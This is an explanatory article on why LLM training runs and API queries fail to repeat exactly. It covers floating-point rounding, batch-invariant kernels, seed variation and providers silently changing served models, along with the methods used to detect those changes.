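# Lack of reproducibility in large language model training and API-based research

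## What the 2023 survey claimed and what "reproducible" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers study the models and also use them as tools, for instance to analyse interviews or to stand in for human participants. In most sciences, someone who repeats an experiment under the same conditions expects the same result. This expectation often fails with large language models. A developer who trains the same model twice can get two different models, and a researcher who sends the same question twice to a company's model can get two different answers.

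*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field and describes sixteen unsolved challenges. The last, "Lack of Reproducibility" (section 2.16), covers the problem in both model training and API-based research in about a page.

### How a model is trained and queried

A model consists of an architecture, which sets the sequence of calculations, and weights, the numbers used in them. The weights start out random. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and then begin pretraining. In each step, the program predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, compares its predictions with the real text, and uses the gradient of the error to shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and a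 full run repeats the step many thousands of times. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, such as examples of good answers.

Training uses randomness by design in two places, the starting weights and the order of the training texts. The program draws both from a random-number generator whose output depends only on one number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same starting weights and order.

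To answer a question, the trained model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so no deliberate randomness remains.

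Most users of commercial models can reach them only through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send text and settings to the company's computers and receive text back. These users know the model's name and what they sent, but they cannot inspect the weights or check whether the company has changed them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, adds that users also cannot see which other requests the server is handling at the same time, although these can affect the answer.

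### The complaint in section 2.16

Kaddour and colleagues argue that scientists need reproducible results to verify claims and catch errors in experiments, and that those who build on a result nobody can reproduce may waste their effort. They grant that others use "reproducibility" more broadly, citing Wikipedia, but limit their discussion to "repeatability", which they define as "the ability to repeat experimental outcomes exactly".

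On training, their argument is that large models need many processors working in parallel, and that the scheduling of the work and the communication between machines can vary from run to run. They list three sources of randomness:

1. Lock-free parallelism, in which processors update shared weights without waiting for one another, so that the order of the updates depends on timing.
2. Floating-point precision. When several devices each compute part of a gradient, the order in which the program sums the parts can change the total.
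3. Fast operations that do not guarantee the same result each time, which developers prefer because the alternatives are much slower.

They add that some training datasets are, for financial, privacy and legal reasons, only lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the pages again. If pages have changed since the curator collected them, two teams using "the same" dataset can train on different text.

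The 2023 survey also makes three complaints about served models. The provider can retrain, modify or replace the model without telling anyone. Even when the provider announces an update, users do not know whether they will keep access to the older version. The output often varies even at temperature zero.

There was little evidence for either complaint at the time. For variation at temperature zero, Kaddour and colleagues cite two Twitter posts and one paper. For unannounced change, they rely on a then-new study, which they call preliminary, that found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Readers can't tell from the survey how often these failures occur or how much they matter, though the limited evidence doesn't make either complaint wrong.

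The section offers a one-sentence remedy for served models: "An easy fix is to rely exclusively on open-source LLMs." It cites the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, but gives no test or argument. It proposes nothing for training runs. Keeping a copy of the weights clearly protects a user from silent replacement and withdrawal. It is less certain to eliminate variation at temperature zero, which Thinking Machines also reports for open-source software on a user's own hardware.

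### Why the order of addition matters

The second source on the training list arises because the order of the terms can change a computed sum, although it does not change the exact sum. Computers mostly store numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines explains the consequence with an imaginary machine that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the machine stores 1250 and loses the remaining 3.4.

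Suppose the same machine adds 1230, 4 and 4, rounding each result to the nearest value it can store. Working from left to right, it gets 1234, stores 1230, adds the second 4, and stores 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1238, and stores 1240.

Real computers keep more digits and show the same effect. Let 1e20 stand for a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Then

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0, but 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1.

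In the first line, the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to the huge number; in the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. This also happens with less extreme values. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in ten thousand shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

In training, a different total means the next step starts from very slightly different weights. When the model answers a question, it slightly changes the token probabilities, which matters when two candidates are almost tied. Riley Goodside reported in a 2022 Twitter post, which the survey cites, that GPT-3's output at temperature zero could vary when the top two tokens were less than one percent apart. Once a single token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too, because the model chooses each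 token based on those before it.

Even with rounding, a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total every time. In a test from Thinking Machines, a graphics processor multiplies the same two tables of numbers a thousand times, and every result is identical to the last bit. Results vary only if something changes the order of the additions between runs.

### Exact repetition, statistical agreement and replication

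Repeatability, in the survey's sense, is the strictest of three standards. Statistical agreement is looser, allowing repeated runs to differ in detail as long as their averages match within a stated margin. The third standard, replication, requires a new study with different models, data or prompts to reach the same conclusion.

The looser standard has support outside language-model research. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) treats bit-for-bit identity as a reasonable expectation for most computations but not all. One of its examples is floating-point arithmetic on parallel processors, where runs on the same input can give slightly different numbers. Each of those numbers is equally credible as an approximation with a known uncertainty. By this standard, the survey's second source of randomness need not count as a failure if someone has measured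 the spread and found it acceptable.

The words themselves are a trap, because fields use them differently. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces the muddle. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout, a pioneer of the subject, took "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same data, a check so mechanical that "a clerk can do it". Analytical chemists use the word for the spread between laboratories and keep "repeatability" for the spread within one. They relate the two by a formula:

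s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, s_L² is the between-laboratory variance, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. In this tradition repeatability is a quantity, so a chemist would report the size of s_r rather than call a measurement "irrepeatable".

Computer scientists have not agreed on what "reproducible" means. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), their main professional society, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the society was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences. Both before and after the swap, ACM asked for agreement "with stated precision", which is looser than "exactly". *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found a "bewildering range" of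 terms in the study of language by computer. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes attempts to repeat studies that used commercial models and concludes that these attempts fit neither ACM term. The model may have changed since the first study, so the measuring system may no longer be the same, even though nobody chose a different one.

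### Two runs with the same score

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the first two standards can differ. It uses Pythia, a family of small language models whose data, code and weights are all public. The researchers took five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained each nine more times with the same code, data and settings, changing only the seed and therefore the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. With the original runs, this gave ten models of each size, or fifty in total.

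On multiple-choice tests, models of the same size scored about the same. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both of the largest size, and both had suffered sudden jumps in error during training. Then van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Between models that differed only in seed, kappa settled at about 0.5. To get a feeling for that number, suppose that every question has four options and that both models use them equally often. Chance agreement is then 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that the models agree on 62.5 percent of the questions. They part ways on more than a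 third of them and still earn nearly the same mark, much as two pupils can each get sixty questions out of a hundred right without getting the same sixty right.

The runs agree statistically on accuracy, but no pair would meet a standard of identical outcomes. Scores on tests of gender bias varied widely across seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models. The models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may agree more often. The experiment also changed the seed on purpose, so it does not show how far two runs with the same seed would drift apart, which is the problem the survey describes.

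### What each kind of claim needs

A claim that one training method beats another, or that a model reaches 70 percent on some test, is about an average. It needs statistical agreement, and any reported difference must exceed the spread between runs. A single run cannot establish this, even if others can repeat it exactly.

Claims about particular outputs require a stricter standard. If a researcher reports that a model gave a dangerous answer to a certain prompt, or uses a model to sort individual patients' records, a matching average doesn't help someone check a single case. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It requires metrics to agree within an interval for research claims, and tokens to be identical for forensic audits and for finding the software change that introduced a fault. It also sets an intermediate standard for systems already in use, under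 which the wording may change but the score must stay within a set tolerance.

General claims, such as the claim that larger models answer more accurately, need replication, and exact repetition does little to support them. Gundersen (2020) argues in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* that rerunning an experiment increases confidence in its result, but only new and different experiments can add evidence for the hypothesis behind it. If another team runs the same program on the same hardware, only the people running it have changed. The National Academies also point out that if the code contains a mistake, an exact repetition reproduces it.

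Exact repeatability is still useful for finding errors. Plesser insists on preserving software and data because a failed re-run gives investigators a starting point in looking for the cause. That search is much easier when results should match exactly, because any discrepancy means something differs, whereas a small bug can go unnoticed if its effect falls within a tolerance. But a lack of exact repeatability does not show that results are unsound.

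Kaddour and colleagues define the problem as a failure to repeat outcomes exactly, so one changed digit in a weight is enough to make a training run irreproducible, as is one changed word in an answer. This definition makes irreproducibility easy to show, but it does not separate minor problems from serious ones. Researchers can often deal with rounding differences and variation at temperature zero by running the experiment several times and reporting the spread. Repeated runs do not help when a provider silently replaces a model, because no number of runs on the new one will recover the old one's average. A dataset whose web pages have changed raises the same difficulty, and when a provider withdraws a model altogether, researchers can only attempt replication on another model. In *Risk or Chance?*, which discusses research on how people use computers, Kosch and Feger (2024) rank the dangers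 similarly. They note that a researcher can write down the temperature, but that replacing a whole model may alter results unpredictably. Their primary concern is that older versions of commercial models become unavailable.

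## Why the same training run or the same prompt gives different results

Even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change how the sum is rounded. In training, the rounding difference goes into the weights and affects every later step. A served model's weights don't change, so the difference affects the generated text only when it changes which token is chosen.

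### From a rounding difference to a different model

Developers train large models on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the weights, computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and exchanges it with the others so that all of them apply the same total. Suppose four GPUs hold the gradients a, b, c and d for one weight. One communication method computes ((a + b) + c) + d and another computes (a + b) + (c + d), and the totals can differ in the last digit. The order of addition may change when the developer uses a different number of GPUs or updates the communication software.

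The order of additions can also vary by chance inside a single GPU, which has many cores working in parallel. When several cores contribute to one sum, programmers can let each core add its result as soon as it finishes. This operation, called an atomic add, includes every result, but the order depends on timing. Thinking Machines names only one common language-model operation in which avoiding atomic adds requires much more computation, the gradient calculation of FlashAttention. FlashAttention is a program for the attention layers, where the model relates tokens to one another. A widely used alternative version avoids atomic adds but needs 40 percent more arithmetic.

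If one weight is 0.4127301 in one run and 0.4127302 in the repeat, the two runs compute different gradients from the same next batch, and the difference spreads to many weights. Whether the gap then grows or closes depends on the training process. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this on small image-recognition networks in *The Butterfly Effect*. They removed all randomness from training, copied a network at a chosen moment, changed one copy very slightly and trained both to the end on identical batches. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions.

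To check that the solutions really differed, they measured the error along a straight line from one set of final weights to the other. The error rose in between, so the two networks did not lie in the same low-error region. It still rose after they matched up corresponding neurons, so the two were probably not the same network with its neurons in a different order. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5 percent of training. Raising the learning rate more gradually and using a wider, shallower network both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity.

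Kwok and colleagues perturbed language models only during fine-tuning, which tolerates much larger disturbances, although on some tasks the models with more pretraining were less stable. A language model trained from random weights may well be as fragile in its first steps as the image networks were, but the researchers did not test this.

### How far repeated runs drift apart

Training the same language model twice can give different results even when every seed is fixed. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that such reruns of one configuration ended up to about 0.02 nats apart. The nat is the usual unit of prediction error, and a gap of 0.02 means that one model gives the correct token about 2 percent more probability on average. That is small, but the same rounding noise could also determine whether a run with fewer safeguards stalled. In *Identically Trained Language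 Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that fixing the seed made whole pretraining runs only slightly more alike. The refusal patterns of models with a billion weights correlated at 0.844 between runs from the same seed and 0.814 between runs from different seeds, compared with 0.985 between copies of one run.

Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how closely the answers of the fifty PolyPythias runs, which deliberately varied the seed, agreed during training. Agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, fell to about 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there. Over the rest of training, each model's answers moved closer to its own final answers, but not to those of the other models.

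Few groups have the computing power to repeat such measurements on larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the computing required. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained a model with seven billion weights ten times. Each run took about 15,000 hours of computing on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, so all ten would take about 17 years on a single A100.

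### Pretraining that repeats to the last bit

A developer who fixes the order of every addition can get the same weights again fairly easily if nothing else changes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports training runs that matched bit for bit as long as the GPU driver stayed the same. After a driver update, the training error shifted by roughly 0.001. Getting identical weights also requires exactly four GPUs, because the learning-rate schedule in that code depends on the number of GPUs.

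Large developers have begun to build determinism into their software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic software for pretraining, later training and text generation, and reports minimal loss of speed. The company wants determinism mainly for debugging, because if two runs that should match exactly do not, something is wrong with the hardware or the code.

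Letting outsiders check the run on different machines is harder. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn pretrained on 400 billion tokens. The training took 27.8 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Anyone can repeat any single training step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits. The researchers say it is the first model that can be audited this way.

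A fixed order of addition was not enough to achieve this, because chips differ in other ways too:

- To compute a × b + c, some programs round once at the end and others round after the multiplication as well. Gensyn's software always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while other chips keep them by default. The software sets them to zero everywhere.
- The same seed produces different random numbers on different chips. Gensyn computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so the hardware has no influence on it.
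- Ordinary data loaders change the order of the texts when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn defines one sequence of texts in advance and then divides it among however many GPUs there are.

On the full cluster, the software ran about five times slower than ordinary training code, even though Donaghy and colleagues had switched most of the arithmetic to 8-bit integers to save time. With the usual 16-bit numbers, it was twelve times slower on a single machine. They could therefore train on only a tenth of the text used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and their model scored lower on a standard set of tests, averaging 25.4 against 31.9.

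Checking the whole run is also slow: a complete replay would take about 110 days at the speed they report for one machine with eight H100s. They publish a hash, a short code computed from the training state, for every step so that many volunteers can each check a few steps. The volunteers still have to trust Gensyn's library of operations, which the company describes as proprietary.

### Why temperature zero still varies

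The usual explanation for varying answers at temperature zero is that GPU cores race one another and the sum depends on which finishes first. In September 2025 Thinking Machines rejected this account. Text generation, unlike training, normally involves no atomic adds, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce exactly the same answers. But no user controls the whole set. A server handles requests in batches, because a GPU does one large calculation more efficiently than many small ones, and the variation arises as follows:

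1. A request joins a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is at that moment.
2. The software divides the work among the cores in a way that suits the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can compute entire sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial sums at the end. A sum of a hundred numbers might go to one core, or to five cores in groups of twenty.
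3. The different grouping changes the rounding, which can tip a near tie between two tokens and so change the rest of the answer.

The number of other users' requests being processed can affect a model's answer, but their text does not. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) varied the text of neighbouring requests and found no effect on the answer under observation. For prompts above about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests also stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt.

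The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels (GPU programs that each carry out one operation) for the three operations that involve long sums. The hardest was attention. For a text of 1,000 tokens, standard software might split the sum into four groups of 250, then use a different number of groups when the batch changes. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, with the remainder in a last group, so it splits the same text into three groups of 256 and one of 232.

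To test the kernels, Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. With standard software it got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 later diverged into at least 72 versions. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

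Races between cores still happen in some software. Cankaya found atomic adds in one kernel for models with compressed weights, and the output of those models varied even when nothing else changed. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a similar fault in the attention routine of Nvidia's cuDNN library. Repeating a calculation within one program gave exactly the same result at only 30 percent of positions. The "deterministic" setting in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for such work, did not help, but switching off the routine did, with no loss of speed. Batch size is the main cause of variation in ordinary serving, but researchers cannot assume it is the only one.

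### What else has to stay the same

Batch invariance protects a user from changes in traffic, but not from changes of equipment. Cankaya got identical bits without any special kernels by holding the following fixed:

- the model of GPU
- the versions of all the software
- the quantization, which is the format used to store the weights in fewer bits
- the number of GPUs that share each layer
- the batch size

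Two GPUs of the same type, rented from different companies, gave identical results, so small manufacturing differences do not matter. Quantization and numerical precision had the largest effects on the results, while batch size and the number of GPUs had some of the smallest. API users know almost none of these settings. The provider could record them, and only the batch size changes from moment to moment, which is a single number for each pass through the model.

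Small numerical effects can change a test score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models at temperature zero in twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics competition was nine percentage points. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one counts for more than three points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Long answers are affected more than short ones because they contain more places where the most likely next tokens are nearly tied.

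Yuan and colleagues recommend more precise arithmetic. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, while FP32 keeps about seven. Only 2.2 percent of the reasoning model's answers to the 500 problems diverged in FP32, compared with more than 90 percent in BF16. But FP32 doubles the memory and the running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores most of the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation.

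*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that greater precision makes changes rare, but that no level of precision rules them out. The two most probable tokens were compared at 2.6 million positions. At about one position in a hundred, the first token was at most about 10 percent more probable than the second, and at one in ten thousand it was at most about 0.1 percent more probable. Near ties thus become rarer in proportion to the gap, so rounding errors ten times smaller will change about a tenth as many tokens.

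Cooper and colleagues therefore developed ReproFuse, which fixes the order of addition across GPU models as well. With default software, between 31 and 100 percent of problems, depending on the language model and the test, got a different answer text on at least one of three types of Nvidia GPU. With LayerCast, at most 0.51 percent did. With ReproFuse, only one problem did across twelve combinations of language model and test. ReproFuse makes the outputs of the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, identical to the last bit on all three GPUs. The outputs of the attention layers still differ slightly on the H100, and nobody has yet confirmed that the method works on other manufacturers' chips.

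They also found differences caused by the prompt rather than by arithmetic. Llama 3.2's standard prompt format includes the current date, so the model received different text when a test ran past midnight. For this reason alone, up to 37.6 percent of answers differed between GPUs until they held the date constant.

The number of GPUs needs a separate remedy. When a model is too big or too slow for one GPU, several can share each layer, and each then computes part of a sum. Going from two GPUs to four regroups the terms, whatever the batch size. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, measured the effect in twelve set-ups with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. On competition problems, Qwen3-8B gave twelve different answers in twelve set-ups with ordinary software and still almost eight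 with batch-invariant kernels. Their solution is to add in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on:

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can do all of this, two can take half each, or four can take one pair each. The additions are the same in every case. With this scheme, all twelve set-ups gave the same answer.

### The price of identical answers

In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines, a server running a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard software and 42 seconds, about 60 percent longer, with the batch-invariant kernels. The company had done little to optimise these kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, later reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent. The pairwise scheme of Zhang and colleagues, which also keeps results the same when the number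 of GPUs changes, adds 22 to 63 percent to the running time.

Other projects avoid much of this slowdown. LLM-42, which *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* also describes, generates text at full speed, checks it against a slower deterministic calculation, and goes back to correct any mismatch. It runs this check only for requests that need repeatable answers. *Detent* (November 2026) notes that serving programs choose their kernels based on the current batch. It keeps batch information out of that choice and reports nearly the speed of standard software. Slowdown is therefore becoming a weaker reason for providers not to offer repeatable answers.

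Developers also want bit-identical results for reinforcement learning, in which a serving program generates answers and a separate training program adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers were. Because the two programs add numbers in different orders, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made training collapse partway through unless the researchers applied a statistical correction. When both programs produced identical bits, training went smoothly without the correction. Zhang and colleagues' model solved 73 percent of a set of school mathematics problems after training with identical bits, compared with 60 percent after ordinary training.

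Researchers who only need averages often don't need identical outputs. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a study run twice with the same model and batch-invariant server, but on two different Nvidia GPUs. The output differed for about 58 percent of requests, but no accuracy figure changed by more than one percentage point, and all nine main results that the researchers recomputed stayed the same. The study used one small model and two closely related GPUs, and scores would vary more for a reasoning model on a 30-problem test. For such cases, Yuan and colleagues advise running the test several times with random sampling and reporting the mean with error bars, or using FP32 if there is only time for a single run at temperature zero.

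## Models that change or disappear behind an API

Server load and hardware can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. Providers can also change the model itself. They may point a general name, such as "gpt-3.5-turbo", at a newer version. Researchers can avoid this by requesting a snapshot, a version with its own date or number that the provider presents as fixed. But they can't prevent the provider from altering something behind the snapshot or withdrawing the model.

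### When a general name moves

General model names and fixed ones can look much alike. In Google Cloud's documentation, "gemini-2.0-flash" updated automatically, while "gemini-2.0-flash-001" was the stable version it pointed to. Providers usually announce when a general name switches to a new model. Google's changelog records that "gemini-flash-latest" switched to Gemini 3 Flash on January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. If a paper gives only the general name, readers have to work out the model from the date of the experiment.

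In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) recorded two of these switches by sending the same 1,000 questions to gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day, starting on March 5, 2023. They measured what share of the words in its answers also appeared in reference answers. The share averaged 28.2 percent until March 23, about 29.6 percent from March 24 to June 27, and 24.6 percent after that. The rise in March was 17 times its standard error, and the fall in June was 142 times its standard error. When they split each of the last two periods in half, the halves did not differ significantly. The model evidently changed in steps, so a result from April still held in May but might not hold in July.

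### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

For its claim that served models change without notice, the 2023 survey relied on Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks, with the temperature at 0.1. The revised version of the paper gives these results for GPT-4 on seven of the tasks:

| Task and measure | March | June |
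|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in an interval, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey questions, answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems, code accepted as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that require several Wikipedia searches, correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |
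| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5's scores sometimes moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4's. On the prime-number task, for example, GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

These differences are too large to be sampling noise. On the opinion survey, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, only 2.8 percent of answers changed for March and 7.0 percent for June. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed.

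The first version of the paper became famous for reporting a larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number task, from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model would have scored 100 percent by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They ran the snapshots on 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". The results showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but did not show that it had lost an ability.

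The revised test uses 500 primes and 500 composites. If the snapshots scored the same on the primes as before, their accuracy on the composites, c, follows from the overall averages:

March: (97.6 + c) / 2 = 84.0, so c = 70.4 percent

June: (2.4 + c) / 2 = 51.1, so c = 99.8 percent

The paper's breakdown of the June answers confirms the second figure. GPT-4 correctly identified a composite in 49.9 percent of all questions and wrongly called a prime composite in 48.8 percent. Half the questions used composites and half used primes, so GPT-4 got 99.8 percent of the composites and 2.4 percent of the primes right. Its score was close to 50 percent because it answered "composite" 98.7 percent of the time (the paper misprints this sum as 99.7).

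The March figure is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's test. A model that almost always guesses "prime" should get almost every composite wrong, not 70 percent of them right. The likely reason is that the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded those with a factor below 30, so none could be recognised as composite from its last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67 percent of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that recognised only these and called everything else prime would score 67 percent, close to the 70 percent calculated above. This explanation is an inference from the published figures, but the March answers that Chen and colleagues print fit it. GPT-4 rejected 16450 because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5, but missed that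 4323 is divisible by 3.

The two teams also disagree about whether the March snapshot tested for primes. Both quote the same GPT-4 answer about 19997, which lists the possible divisors and then concludes that none of them divides the number. Chen and colleagues consider this correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model never did the divisions. When Chen and colleagues asked again, GPT-4 did go through the divisors one by one.

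Other results in the revised paper support the distinction between behaviour and ability. The June snapshot of GPT-4 lost points on the programming problems because it put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, GPT-4's score rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June. For happy numbers, the prompt asked the model to work step by step. The March snapshot did, and wrote an average of 2,164 characters, while the June snapshot averaged ten characters. Without that instruction, the two snapshots scored 27 and 32 percent, so June's low score came mainly from skipping the working.

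A prompt that worked in March failed in June, and for reproducibility it makes little difference whether the model had lost an ability or merely stopped following an instruction. But the snapshots had different dates in their names and were available side by side, so a researcher who had requested the March version could still use it in June. The study therefore does not show that OpenAI secretly changed a fixed model.

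### Changes behind a fixed name

To find out whether a fixed name still stands for the same model, an auditor has to compare its outputs with a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. They tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. For each, they collected one set of texts from the endpoint and another by running Meta's weights themselves, with the same prompts and random sampling at temperature 1. To measure how similar two texts were, they counted the positions at which both had the same character. The distance between the two sets is then, apart from scaling,

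D = (average match within set 1) + (average match within set 2) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

If texts from the same set match at ten positions on average and texts from different sets match at seven, D is 10 + 10 − 2 × 7 = 6. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. The auditor repeatedly draws two sets from the reference weights to see how large D gets by chance, and flags the endpoint if its D is larger than nearly all of these values.

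In trials with deliberately altered models, the test usually detected a difference with only ten texts per prompt. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights, even though Gao and colleagues accepted a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit version. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed every test, as the paper discloses. The audit shows that some providers were not serving quite the model they named, but not that any model changed over time, because an endpoint may have differed from the reference since its first day.

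Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for change over time by comparing each endpoint with its own past. Some providers return the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model computed. These contain much more information than the chosen token, but they fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares averages:

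1. Send a one-letter prompt, "x", many times, and ask for one token of output each time, together with the log-probabilities of the top candidates.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. For each candidate token, calculate its average log-probability in both periods and take the size of the difference. The test statistic, S, is the mean of these differences.
4. Shuffle the responses from both periods into two random groups, recalculate S, and repeat many times. If few shuffles give an S as large as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed.

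If the averages for two candidates move from −0.5 to −0.7 and from −1.2 to −1.1, the differences are 0.2 and 0.1, and S is their mean, 0.15. In the laboratory, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. An altered model had a higher S than an unaltered one about 91 percent of the time. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the test every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

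The researchers then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four were at five companies that host open-weight models, where endpoints changed slightly more than once a year on average. The other three were at Microsoft's Azure, including one on GPT-4o, and at xAI, on Grok 4. They found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, where they would have found about six at the average rate for all providers. Using an open-weight model through someone else's server therefore does not protect a user from unannounced changes.

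Nobody outside the providers knows what happened in these 37 cases. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text. Two of the 37 changes are counted twice because the same model was offered in free and paid versions.

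The test will also have missed some changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was far above the endpoint's usual fluctuation and rose above 1.0, which means that the candidates' probabilities had shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The finding for OpenAI therefore rules out large shifts in the first token after "x", but not small shifts or changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

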